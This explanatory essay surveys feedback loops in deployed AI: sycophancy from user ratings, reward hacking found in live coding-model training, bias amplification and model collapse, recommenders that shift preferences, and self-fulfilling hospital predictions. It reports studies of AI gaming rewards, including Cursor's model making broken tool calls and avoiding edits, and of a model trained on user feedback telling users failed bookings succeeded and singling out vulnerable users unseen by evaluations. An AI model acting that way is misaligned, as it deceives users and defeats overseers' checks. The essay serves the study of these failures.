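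The new version of OpenAI's model flattered people, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial alone, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. In a hypothetical case, a candid reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the ratings count for a fifth of the total, the candid reply scores higher, at 0.74 to 0.66. If they count for two fifths, the flattering reply scores higher, at 0.72 to 0.68.

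OpenAI's standard tests before release generally looked good. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy, but none of the tests used to approve a release measured it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. Users in a small trial seemed to like it, and the company trusted that result over the testers. The trial's measures included thumbs ratings, so OpenAI was partly checking the model against the same proxy it had used in training.

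OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April 2025, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. OpenAI said in its first public statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

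OpenAI then added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some versions early, and announce small updates. It said it was ultimately responsible for interpreting users' feedback correctly.

The episode is good evidence that ratings can be a poor proxy for users' interests. It is weaker evidence of gradual drift, since the problem appeared within days of a single update and a suitable test might have caught it. OpenAI also hasn't shown how much of the change came from the thumbs signal rather than the rest of the update.

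### A new version every five hours

Cursor, a company that makes AI programming tools, retrains much more often. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how the company updates its coding model, Composer, from live use. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words or fragments of words) from people's work with the current version and converts their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests the result for obvious deterioration and releases it. The whole cycle takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version being trained. Older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helped.

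In a comparison on live users, Composer's edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and responses came 10.3% faster. But Cursor also found two ways the model was gaining reward without doing better work.

Cursor's model Composer uses tools to read files and run commands. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call, so these calls never counted against the model. Composer began making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. If success scores 1 and failure scores −1, attempting a task with a 30% chance of success scores −0.4 on average, while a discarded example scores zero. Cursor's data had selective labels, like a bank's loan records, until it fixed the problem by counting broken calls as failures.

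The second failure came from a part of the reward that depended on the edits Composer made. Composer could lose points for a bad edit but not for asking a question, so it started asking users to clarify their requests when an edit was risky, and its editing rate began to fall. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes such cheating easier to catch. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score, but real users who are trying to get something done will object, so each attempt works like a bug report. This is plausible for programming, where people often find out quickly that code doesn't run. Cursor later reported that creating synthetic tasks on a large scale could also lead to unexpected cheating.

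Even so, Cursor's monitoring caught the avoided edits, and Jackson and colleagues do not say that users' complaints helped. They acknowledge that their argument also depends on the reward capturing what users want. Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour. If it writes code with a security flaw that nobody discovers for six months, the training data will record the edit as one the user was happy to keep.

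### When users reward what harms them

Live feedback offers less protection when users like the harmful behaviour or can't see it. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested such cases, starting with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and rated the model's replies. The researchers then repeatedly retrained the model on conversations with especially good or bad ratings.

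In one setting, the assistant tried to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to react badly when told about an error, so the assistant learned to say the booking had succeeded. In another, people told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and rated it highly if it encouraged them. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds of retraining.

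Williams and colleagues then changed the therapy setting so that only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from what they revealed about themselves, and it gave everyone else suitable advice. A reviewer who read 50 conversations at random would have a 36% chance of seeing none from the vulnerable group. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between this model and the original.

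The attempted remedies worked only partly. Adding conventional safety examples, even as 75% of the training data, improved the model's scores on the standard tests but did little to reduce the harm in therapy conversations. Using another model to filter out harmful conversations often helped more, but with this filter the booking assistant stopped lying about its failed bookings and began talking people out of their trips. A model acting as judge could recognise the more blatant harm, but only when given conversations like those used in training, which an outsider wouldn't normally have.

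The researchers used simulated users instead of real people and designed the feedback to be exploitable. They obtained similar results with other models, but the largest had only 27 billion parameters. The experiments show that training on ratings can produce harm aimed at a minority, but not how often commercial training does so.

The GPT-4o episode gives Cursor's argument some support, because feedback from real users helped OpenAI notice the problem within two days. But that update changed the model's behaviour broadly, whereas a fault affecting only 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users would have reached ten million people while barely changing the average rating.

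Some developers recognise that ratings are too narrow to use alone. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a scoring model that predicts whether users will give a reply a "Love" reaction. Across ten past updates, its predictions correlated at 0.95 with the actual rate of such reactions. But the score mainly captured positive tone, so the developers recommend combining it with separate checks on helpfulness, accuracy and safety.

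Interest in learning from users is still growing. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) argues for continually updating deployed models from their conversations. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) presents a method for training on the user's next message, so people can give feedback without pressing a button. A developer can't tell from either kind of feedback whether the model satisfied an existing preference or helped create it.

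### When one model labels data for the next

A developer that ignores users' ratings may still train on its model's output, for example when a photo service's automatic tags end up on the web. Taori and Hashimoto found that the effect depends largely on what the model does when it is uncertain. Suppose a data set has photographs of four nurses and two doctors, and nothing in the pictures distinguishes them. A model that always chooses the likelier label will tag every new photograph "nurse". Six new photographs raise the share of nurses in the data from 67% to 83%, and another twelve raise it to 92%. A model that randomly tags two thirds of new photographs as nurses keeps the share at about 67%, but its tags are right only 56% of the time, compared with 67% for always choosing "nurse".

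Taori and Hashimoto call a training method faithful if the model's outputs have nearly the same bias as its training data. Let δ be the largest difference between the two at the start. If each round adds m examples labelled by people and k labelled by the model, the total increase in bias never exceeds

δ(m + k)/m,

provided that δ doesn't grow as the data set does. The limit is 2δ if the model labels half of the new examples and 5δ if it labels 80%.

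In one experiment, half the pictures in a data set showed dogs. The model labelled 80% of the new pictures, but the share it identified as dogs rose by only 0.8 percentage points over about 90 rounds, and its overall accuracy improved. A second experiment used pictures of activities in which 70% of the people were women. The first model labelled 90% of the people as women, so δ was at least 20 points and the formula gave no useful limit. That share rose to 97% after 16 rounds, and it reached 95% even when human annotators labelled half the new pictures.

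A similar pattern appeared in generated text. When a small language model searched for the most probable continuation of each sentence, the average number of repetitive quotation marks per output rose from 2.5 to 5.7. When it chose randomly among likely words, the average rose only from 0.4 to 0.6. These experiments assume a steady supply of new human examples from an unchanging source.

In *Fairness Feedback Loops*, Wyllie, Shumailov and Papernot (2024) trained sequences of image generators, each on its predecessor's pictures, and classifiers, each on its predecessor's labels. With a data set of celebrity faces, one of the two gender groups eventually disappeared from the generated images. Mixing in an equal amount of original data greatly slowed the damage. Choosing more balanced training examples also helped in most cases, but it couldn't restore fairness for racial groups that the first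 generator had rarely produced.

The study also showed how a developer could miss the drift entirely by evaluating a new model against an old model's labels. In one set of tests, classifiers scored nearly 100% for accuracy and almost perfectly for fairness when the researchers compared them with the previous classifier's labels, but their performance and fairness had deteriorated when measured against the original data.

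Proskurina, Gourru and Velcin (2026), in *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon*, looked for the same effect in a small language model. They trained it for five rounds on biographies that it had partly written itself, then tested how well it recognised men's and women's professions. A score for the gap between the sexes rose from 13.2 to 19.4. The model also got better at predicting its training text, but this may not be a sign of progress because it had written about half of that text.

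The researchers present growing bias as an early warning of wider decline. The results after one round support this view, since the gap had risen to 15.8 while a test of general knowledge had barely changed. By the fifth round, the knowledge score had fallen from 42% to 32%, so the wider decline was visible too. Bias alone would have been an unreliable warning when the model wrote whole biographies from a few examples, because the gap rose at first and then returned almost to its starting point. By then, the model was doing no better than chance on the knowledge test.

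### Does synthetic data ruin later models?

Researchers call the wider decline model collapse. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) brought it to public attention. According to the paper, models trained on other models' output first lose rare material and later produce a narrow range of content that bears little resemblance to the original. Chance alone can cause the first loss. If one sentence in a thousand uses a rare expression, a random sample of a thousand sentences has a 37% chance of missing it. A model that learns only from a sample without the expression cannot recover it.

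Their experiment with a small language model gave a less alarming result than the theory. Performance fell when each version was trained only on its predecessor's text, but it fell only slightly when the researchers kept 10% of the original data.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers don't delete human data each time they train. In their experiments with children's stories, language models got worse when synthetic text replaced the earlier data, but not when it was added to them. A simple mathematical model explains the difference. If each generation's data replace the last, every generation adds the same amount of error, so ten generations produce ten times the error of one. If the data accumulate, successive generations add 1, 1/4, 1/9 and so on of that amount, so the total is 1.55 times the error of one generation after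 ten generations and never exceeds 1.65 times. Even with accumulated data, however, an image model still got slowly worse and stopped generating details such as glasses.

Part of the dispute is over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers. In one case, an image generator's error doubled by the fifth round and then levelled off. One group of researchers called this collapse because the error had risen, while another took it as evidence against collapse because the error had stopped rising. Schaeffer and colleagues think future models are unlikely to fail catastrophically, but expect some rare material to disappear, often at the expense of particular groups of people.

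The debate has continued in later work. *Context Collapse* (2026) cites a proof that even 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving further. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) notes that accumulating data can leave a model worse than one trained on real data alone. These findings are compatible with those of Gerstgrasser and colleagues, because an error can stay within a limit and still be higher than necessary.

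*Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning* (2026) reports that synthetic data may strengthen a model's best skills while weakening its poorer ones. A developer could therefore see a steady average score while people who depend on the weaker skills get worse service.

Some developers can prevent this more easily than others. *SynthSentry* (2026) points out that the usual remedies assume a developer controls the loop, knows which model generated the data, or has reliable labels. Cursor controls its loop and knows which version produced each edit. A company that collects text from the web may have none of these advantages, and the output of many other companies' models may be responsible for what its next model loses.

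## Can a system be aligned with a target that it moves?

OpenAI could correct GPT-4o's flattery because users still regarded flattery as a fault. If a system changes what its users want, they may be happy with the change, and surveying them would then reveal no problem. A designer can try to avoid rewarding such changes in training. But people's wants also change for good reasons, sometimes with a system's help, so the designer also has to decide whether to serve people's past, present or possible future wants.

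### Incentives that training can hide

A news recommender can raise its accuracy by making its readers more predictable. Krueger and colleagues call an incentive for a behaviour present if the behaviour would improve the system's score. The incentive is hidden if the training method would not teach the system the behaviour, however long training lasted, and revealed if it would. A system pursues the incentive if it behaves this way.

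Suppose some readers are hard to predict, so driving them away would raise the recommender's accuracy. The recommender then has an incentive to do so, but the incentive stays hidden if training compares each prediction with the next click and doesn't account for who comes back. Training that does account for who comes back reveals the incentive, but the recommender may still not act on it, perhaps because it has too little data to learn which articles drive those readers away.

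Changing the training method can reveal a hidden incentive. Krueger and colleagues demonstrated this with "unit tests", tasks so simple that a revealed incentive will almost certainly show in the system's behaviour. In one, a learner predicts two random numbers in each round. Both average zero, so zero is the best prediction for each. But whenever the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first will be exactly zero in the next round.

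Suppose both numbers otherwise have a variance of 1. Predicting zero for both gives an average squared error of 2 per round. Always predicting slightly more than 0.5 for the second number raises its error to about 1.25 but eliminates the error on the first, so the total falls to about 1.25. The learner reduces its total error by making its own task easier, even though each of these predictions raises the expected error in the round when it is made.

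Ordinary training passed the test, because it adjusts the model only to reduce the current round's error. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. A learner that happens to predict above 0.5 soon has an easier task, scores well and gets copied. With large populations, the learners often failed the test, and more frequent copying made failure more likely. The measure of error did not change. A company that keeps whichever version of a model does best on live users is selecting models in much the same way.

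Another test is a prisoner's dilemma that an agent plays against its own previous move. Cooperating loses half a point now and earns a full point in the next round. It stands for any sacrifice now that changes the environment to the system's later advantage. The researchers told the agent to count only the current round, so it should never cooperate. Population-based training often produced cooperation anyway. Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action from past results, also produced it in 10 of 30 runs under particular starting conditions. Because the Q-learning agent seldom changed its move, its cooperative moves mostly followed other cooperative moves, and it credited the current move with points that the previous one had earned.

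Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner makes its environment easier, it then moves to another copy, and a different learner gets the benefit. In both tests, this reduced failures almost to the level seen in ordinary training, although agents in small populations with very frequent copying still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

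Krueger and colleagues tested context swapping, which rotates models between copies of an environment, in a simulated news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. By assumption, readers became more interested in whatever the service showed them, and those who liked their articles visited more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but readers' interests also changed faster and further. This extra drift appeared only in recommenders that were more than about 60% accurate, so a developer who tested a weak early version could miss it. Context swapping made no significant difference to the drift. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies of the news service became less alike, so what suited readers in one no longer suited those in another. A real platform could rotate its models between groups of users, but those groups would differ from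 the start.

### Leaving opinions out of the score

A more direct approach is to calculate the score so that changing people can't raise it. *Agent Incentives* (2021) represents the problem as a diagram in which arrows show what affects what. A system can have an incentive to control a user's opinions only if a path of arrows leads from its action through those opinions to the score. The paper redesigns a recommender so that its score comes from the clicks predicted by a model of the user's original opinions. Changing the user's opinions then doesn't raise the score, though the system still has an incentive to offer articles the user will like.

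*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) extends this idea to "delicate" things, such as political beliefs. It is hard to say what state these should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing them. A path-specific objective rewards an action for all its effects on the score except those that pass through the delicate thing.

In one illustration of a path-specific objective, an agent has to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns 1 point and the short route earns 10, but a person is blocking the short route, and the agent can push them into a river. Ordinary training teaches the agent to push. A path-specific objective scores each route as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short route. A designer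 could simply penalize pushing people into rivers, but there is no agreed list of penalties for changing someone's politics.

For a recommender, the designer must estimate what users' preferences would have been if the system had not acted to change them. Farquhar and colleagues suggest simulating a default system that the designer trusts, assuming a rule for how preferences normally change, or holding preferences at their current values. They tried all three in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news service. Each reduced the drift in readers' interests with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. Context swapping slowed the drift at first but eventually increased it, because it made the recommender more accurate.

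Some drift remained under every method because these simulated readers grow more interested in anything they see, including articles chosen at random. Removing a system's incentive to change people doesn't prevent it from changing them as a side effect. Farquhar and colleagues therefore require the delicate thing to be stable, meaning that side effects are unlikely to harm it. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable because people already withstand influence from many directions, but the shift in opinions on X is a reason to doubt this.

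The method also requires the designer to start with a correct causal model, a way to observe something as private as a belief, and a forecast of how that belief would have developed otherwise. Over more than one step, experiments alone can't establish the necessary effects, so the designer also needs further assumptions or a simulator. Before any of this, the designer must make a moral choice about what counts as delicate.

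### Penalising the change itself

Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, also deal with side effects by penalising the changes a system causes, whether or not it had an incentive to cause them. They first train a model on past choices to predict how users' preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then compare this forecast with benchmarks they are willing to treat as safe. One is the user's initial preferences, and another is the "natural shift", the change that would occur if the user saw random recommendations.

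During training, the recommender is rewarded for how much users value its choices under their current, initial and natural preferences. The table shows results for simulated users, first for recommenders without the penalty and then for one with it.

| Recommender | Value by current preferences | By initial preferences | By natural preferences | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Considers the next choice only | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
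| Plans ahead | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Plans ahead, with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

The recommender that planned ahead without a penalty satisfied its users most, but only after changing their preferences. Its choices had slightly negative value when judged by users' initial preferences. The penalty largely corrected this, though the total rose partly because the training rewarded exactly that total. The penalty also reduced value by current preferences, which is the engagement a platform earns money from, by about 30%. Facebook's reluctance to lose interactions suggests that a company might well refuse to accept this loss.

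These results assume perfect knowledge of how users' preferences change. A real company would have to train and check its recommender using a model of its users, and Carroll and colleagues also tested that approach. The model ranked the recommenders correctly, but its largest error was for the one without a penalty, which most needed checking. It gave that recommender a total of 7.17 when the true figure was 3.36. The method also requires past data from varied recommenders and a good account of how people choose between items. Its benchmarks are deliberately cautious, so it could penalise a music service for introducing someone to opera.

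### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Both approaches assume that people should be compared with what they were or would have been. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) examine that assumption in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*. They start from the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical description of a system that acts in steps. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward function that scores each step.

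A dynamic-reward Markov decision process includes a set of possible cognitive states for the person, θ, each with its own reward function, R_θ. The transition probabilities, T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a), allow an action a to change both the state of the world, s, and the person's cognitive state. The same event can therefore have a different reward under each cognitive state, and the mathematics doesn't determine which reward should count. Cognitive states include beliefs and moods as well as preferences, because current methods of learning what people want can't reliably separate them.

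In the paper's main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. Bob initially dislikes them, giving 10 points to a round without them and −100 to a round with them. Seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who gives 100 points to a round with them and −100 to a round without them. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his original views.

Suppose the system adds up the scores Bob gives in each round. Leaving him alone for H rounds earns 10H. Showing him conspiracy theories every round earns −100 in the first round and 100 in each later one, for a total of 100H − 200.

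| Rounds | Leave Bob alone | Always show conspiracy theories, as Bob scores it at the time | Always show them, as the original Bob would score it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | −200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | −300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | −1,000 |

From three rounds onwards, the system does best by converting Bob. A company that surveyed him after ten rounds would find him very satisfied.

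Carroll and colleagues argue that we can conclude from these numbers that Bob is better off only if we add up satisfaction over time and treat a point from one version of Bob as equal to a point from another. Philosophers dispute both steps. The original Bob could also object more strongly, scoring the first round at −10,000, and the converted Bob could raise his scores in response, with no natural place to stop.

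In the best counterexample, a person would prefer the system to do nothing, both before and after it influences them. The original version of the person gives 5 points if the system does nothing and 0 if it exerts influence, while the influenced version gives 25 and 20. Over two rounds, doing nothing earns 10 points. Influencing the person once and then stopping earns 25, with 0 from the original version and 25 from the influenced one. The system therefore acts against the preference of both versions, because the influenced version gives higher scores to everything.

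Carroll and colleagues use a second story, with exactly the same numbers, to challenge the idea that a system should always respect the original preferences. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone. She doesn't want her AI personal trainer to nudge her into exercising, but once she has exercised she is glad of the nudges and wants more. Many people who would protect the original Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. A rule that uses only the numbers must treat the two cases the same way. A designer could add information about why the cases differ, but would then have to decide which differences matter morally.

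### Eight objectives compared

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose. Two more of their examples help show where these objectives fail. Derek, whom they adapt from the philosopher Derek Parfit, longs to be a poet but would hate being one. Clickbait attracts readers at first, then leaves them disillusioned with the whole service.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Influence it rewards | Where it leads to inaction |
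|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's at each moment | Changes that make the person easier to please, if there is time to recover the cost | Where influence costs more than it later returns |
| Final reward | The person's at the end, applied to every earlier step | Any change that leaves a more approving person, even in one round | Rarely: it acts on both Bob and Diana |
| Initial reward | The person's at the start | Keeping people as they were, or helping them to a goal they will regret | Where the person objects at first, as Diana does |
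| Natural shifts reward | The one the person would have reached without the system | Whatever that person would favour, including Derek's poetry | Where help would mean improving on the natural course, as with Diana |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person's at each moment, but the system must leave preferences on their natural course | None | Where acting would change the person, as with Bob, Derek and Diana |
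| Myopic reward | The person's now, for the next step only | Changes that pay off immediately, such as clickbait | Where the benefit comes later, as with Diana |
| Privileged reward | That of one version chosen by the designer | Whatever that version favours | Only where that version prefers it |
| ParetoUD | That of every version the person could become | Only changes that no version considers worse than having no system | Where versions disagree strongly, as with Bob, Derek and Diana |

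Every objective that leaves the original Bob alone also leaves Diana on the sofa, except privileged reward, where the designer decides. This is because the two cases have identical numbers, so a designer can't get both right with a cleverer formula of this kind.

Several of these objectives resemble methods that developers already use. Training a recommender to maximise long-term clicks is close to optimising real-time reward, because each click reflects the user's preferences at that moment. Training a language model on people's ratings can resemble optimising final reward, because people rate an answer after reading it, and an answer that wins them over by flattery or by hiding a weakness is rated highly as a result. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons simplify real training, and that their examples prove only that such failures are possible.

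Initial reward can hold users to preferences they no longer have, although it seems the safest choice because the system gains nothing when they change their minds. Suppose Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the developer records his preferences. The system then keeps showing him conspiracy theories, and if he returns to his earlier views, it tries to convert him again, whatever he now says. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in. Retraining on fresh preferences may not help, because a Bob who has seen only conspiracy theories will ask for more of them. His preferences and the model then stop changing, and the developer's records will show that the system is respecting his wishes.

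A system that optimizes initial reward can also move people away from the preferences it is trying to satisfy. Derek's system encourages him to become a poet because he wants to be one, then keeps him writing after he has come to hate it. He gives every later round −10, but those scores don't count under initial reward.

Carroll and colleagues' ParetoUD combines two conditions. A system must be unambiguously desirable, meaning that every version of the person considers it at least as good as having no system. It must also be Pareto efficient among the systems that pass this test, meaning that no other would please one version more without pleasing another less. In their example, Taylor can't choose between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which is better, but both think staying stuck is worst, so the system may encourage either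 career. Few real cases are this convenient, and where no action passes, Carroll and colleagues suggest that developers reconsider whether to build the system at all.

### How far ahead should a system look?

If converting the original Bob raises a system's score only from the third round, a system that looks one round ahead will not convert him. Researchers have therefore proposed limiting a system's horizon, the number of future steps that count towards its score. Carroll and colleagues find that this can help, but that no horizon is safe in general.

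A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it removes the incentive for influence that lowers reward at first and raises it only later. Carroll and colleagues prove a partial converse for simple settings in which nothing is random, the person has two possible cognitive states, and influence is irreversible. If the changed person would give a higher long-run average score than the unchanged person ever could, real-time reward favours influence whenever the horizon is long enough.

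But a system with a short horizon also ignores delayed harm. Clickbait gets the next click but loses the reader's trust later, so only a system with a longer horizon has reason to avoid it. This was one of YouTube's motives for trying longer horizons, although they could in turn reward the system for encouraging compulsive viewing. In another of the paper's examples, influence scores −10 in each of the first two rounds, then 9, 8, 7 and so on, while doing nothing scores 1 per round. Influence has the higher total only for horizons of 6 to 15 rounds, so a developer who tested horizons of 5 and 20 would find no problem at either.

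Retraining can also unintentionally lengthen the horizon over which a system optimizes. In 2016, YouTube recommended videos according to how long it expected people to keep watching in that session. Such a system chooses one video at a time, but its predictions take into account what the viewer does afterwards. Each retraining updates these predictions using sessions that the latest recommendations helped to shape. Carroll and colleagues show that if the predictions are accurate enough and nothing else changes, the process converges on the recommendations that a system planning whole sessions would make. Noisy predictions and changing audiences would weaken this effect, but nobody has measured by how much. Still, a company can't rule out long-range influence just because its model picks one item at a time.

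### Limits, anchors and trade-offs

A designer could specify what influence a particular product may have, instead of searching for one correct objective. Diana signed up for a trainer, so it may encourage her to exercise, but readers of a news feed haven't agreed to let it change their politics. This works best for products with a narrow purpose. Social media and general assistants affect hobbies, travel plans, friendships and votes, and Carroll and colleagues doubt that anyone could write a rule that handles all of these acceptably.

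*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that influence on people's preferences is unavoidable and proposes governing how those preferences develop over time. It divides preferences into immediate wants, practical goals, long-term commitments tied to identity, and abstract values. This division helps with Diana's case, because her wish to stay on the sofa may conflict with one of her own commitments. Kanwal and Tran want changes in people's values to be coherent, grounded in good evidence, free of manipulation and endorsed on reflection. They also want people to end up with more control over their lives. They point out that schools and public health campaigns already shape preferences deliberately.

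Endorsement is the weakest of these tests on its own. The converted Bob endorses his conversion, so a system that relied on his approval would in effect be using final reward. Requiring good evidence better distinguishes him from Diana, because his new preferences depend on false beliefs and hers need not. But someone then has to judge which beliefs are false, and a company may be reluctant to do this for its users, or untrustworthy if it tries.

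Another option is to anchor the system to a measurement that it can't affect. A developer could record users' preferences before they first use the product, or compare their preferences with those of a holdout group. Records made before first use are free of the system's influence but become outdated. *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) notes that values change between generations, through cultural drift and when conditions shift abruptly. A system tied permanently to its launch-day records would resist all such changes, causing society-wide lock-in. If the developer instead updates the records by asking current users, the new records will reflect the system's influence.

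A holdout group partly avoids this dilemma because its members' preferences can change without the system directly changing them. But they still talk to people who use the system and read publishers who write for it. The developer also learns only how preferences developed on average, which may differ from how a given user's would have. And changes that happen without a recommender aren't always good, since people also drift into gambling or loneliness on their own.

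Measurements of what people want are also uncertain. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) warns that a model trained on one snapshot of people's moral choices may not fit their later choices, and recommends following the same people over time. Someone who answers a question differently in March and in June may have changed their mind or may never have had a settled view. Kanwal and Tran add that asking can itself shape the answer. For example, people judge a medical treatment more favourably when told its survival rate than when told the equivalent death rate. An anchor can reduce a system's influence over its own target, but a developer shouldn't treat it as a record of what people truly want.

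Carroll and colleagues conclude that there may be no single optimum when preferences change, but that acceptable trade-offs may still be possible. People help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of which wishes count, and societies hold elections despite proofs that no voting rule satisfies every reasonable condition, so there is good reason not to wait for a perfect objective. But a friend influences a few people, who can argue back, while a recommender may apply one trade-off to millions and then retrain on their reactions. Its developer should therefore say before release which changes in people the system may cause and whose judgement will count, because people asked for approval afterwards may already have been influenced by the system.

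## How can an audit tell drift the system caused from drift it did not?

A developer that says before release which changes its system may cause will later have to show which changes it did cause. The cause of a change also determines the remedy. If a hospital's patients have changed because the local population is ageing, the hospital should probably retrain its model on recent records. If the model itself has altered the records, the recent ones are the least reliable, and retraining on them can make the model worse.

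An auditor can observe only what happened with the system running. Suppose a bank starts using a model to set interest rates in January, when 5.0% of its borrowers default, and 5.5% default in December. The model's effect is the difference between 5.5% and what the December default rate would have been without it. If the bank had kept its old method for some similar customers and 5.3% of them defaulted in December, the model would account for 0.2 points of the rise and outside causes for 0.3. If only 4.8% of them defaulted, the model would account for 0.7 points, more than the entire rise.

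An auditor can compare the bank's customers with people under the old method, which measures the effect of adopting the model, or with people under the January version, never updated, which measures the effect of retraining it. An auditor investigating harm that emerged after release needs the second comparison, because a model can be better than the method it replaced and still get worse every month.

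### Monitoring can reward a harmful model

Hospitals often judge a predictive model by how well its predictions match what happens to patients. In *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020) simulated how this can go wrong, using records of 31,269 intensive-care stays in which about 10% of patients died. As with the death-prediction model described earlier, doctors who trust the model stop treating the patients it flags, some who would have survived die, and the next version of the model learns from those deaths.

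Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would die even with full treatment. The model flags 80 of them and, by mistake, 180 of the other 900. If doctors act on every flag and all the flagged patients die, the hospital records 280 deaths, of which the model predicted 260. The share of deaths it predicted appears to rise from 80% to 93%. The records show no false alarms, because everyone the model wrongly flagged has died.

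In the simulation without this loop, a model retrained every year did much better than one trained on data from 1996 and 1997 and never updated, but with the loop, the model that was never updated did better. Adam and colleagues also tracked AUC, a standard measure of the probability that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random patient who survived. AUC stayed steady over about 50 updates while the false-alarm rate on unaffected test data kept rising. AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so it can stay the same while the model flags patients further and further down the ranking.

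Retraining only on the past year's data was one of the worst methods, although earlier research had found it the best way to adapt when the same hospital changed its record system. Leaving every flagged patient out of later training data was the most effective remedy the researchers tried. The damage also built up more slowly when doctors sometimes overruled the model. Adam and colleagues describe their simulation as a worst case because in it, every false alarm that a doctor accepts becomes a death.

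For a hospital model that predicts deaths, one proposed check is whether the share of deaths that the model predicted rises significantly after launch. In tests, this check detected the feedback loop after 20 to 440 new cases. But the share would also rise if the model had really improved or if the new patients' deaths were easier to predict, so the hospital would still have to find out why it rose.

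Monitoring a model can also give misleading results even if the model is never retrained. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical hospital that has been giving radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer. To reduce overtreatment, it decides to treat only those whom a model expects to live longest. Patients with fast-growing tumours die sooner, but their tumours respond better to radiation, so the hospital stops treating the patients it was helping. The table uses invented survival rates and assumes equal numbers of each kind of patient.

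| Policy | Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | Overall survival | Model's AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 60% | 40% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Treat only slow-growing tumours | 60% | 25% | 42.5% | 0.68 |

The model now appears better at telling the two groups apart, but only because its use has shortened the lives of one of them. A calibration check, which compares predicted probabilities with actual frequencies, would at least show a change, since the model still predicts 40% survival for a group in which 25% now survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, for threshold rules like this one, a model calibrated both before and after deployment has not changed patients' outcomes, either because it changed nobody's treatment or because it changed treatment only where treatment has no effect.

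A model can also lose accuracy because it directs effective treatment to high-risk patients, who then recover. A hospital that withdrew every model whose accuracy fell might therefore withdraw its most useful one. An auditor who knows the earlier treatment policy can sometimes tell whether a change in accuracy means patients are doing better or worse. In the radiotherapy example, only patients with fast-growing tumours get different treatment, so a higher AUC must mean that those patients are doing worse. This holds only if the hospital previously treated everyone alike and the mix of patients hasn't changed. Van Amsterdam and colleagues recommend this reasoning only for investigating a model that a hospital deployed without a proper evaluation.

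A loop can also hide changes that the model did not cause. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) gives the example of ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. If a hospital refuses ECMO to stem-cell transplant patients because a model puts their chance of survival below 10%, it won't discover that better machines could now save more of them. *The self-fulfilling prophecy in medicine* (2024) points out that even a correct prediction can prevent learning. The records look the same for a patient who would have died anyway and a patient who died because doctors withdrew treatment.

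### Finding out what would have happened

Any comparison requires knowing whom the model affected. A researcher quoted in Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?* recommends that health systems track everyone their models affect. Without that record, an auditor can't separate patients whose doctors saw an alert from those whose doctors never did.

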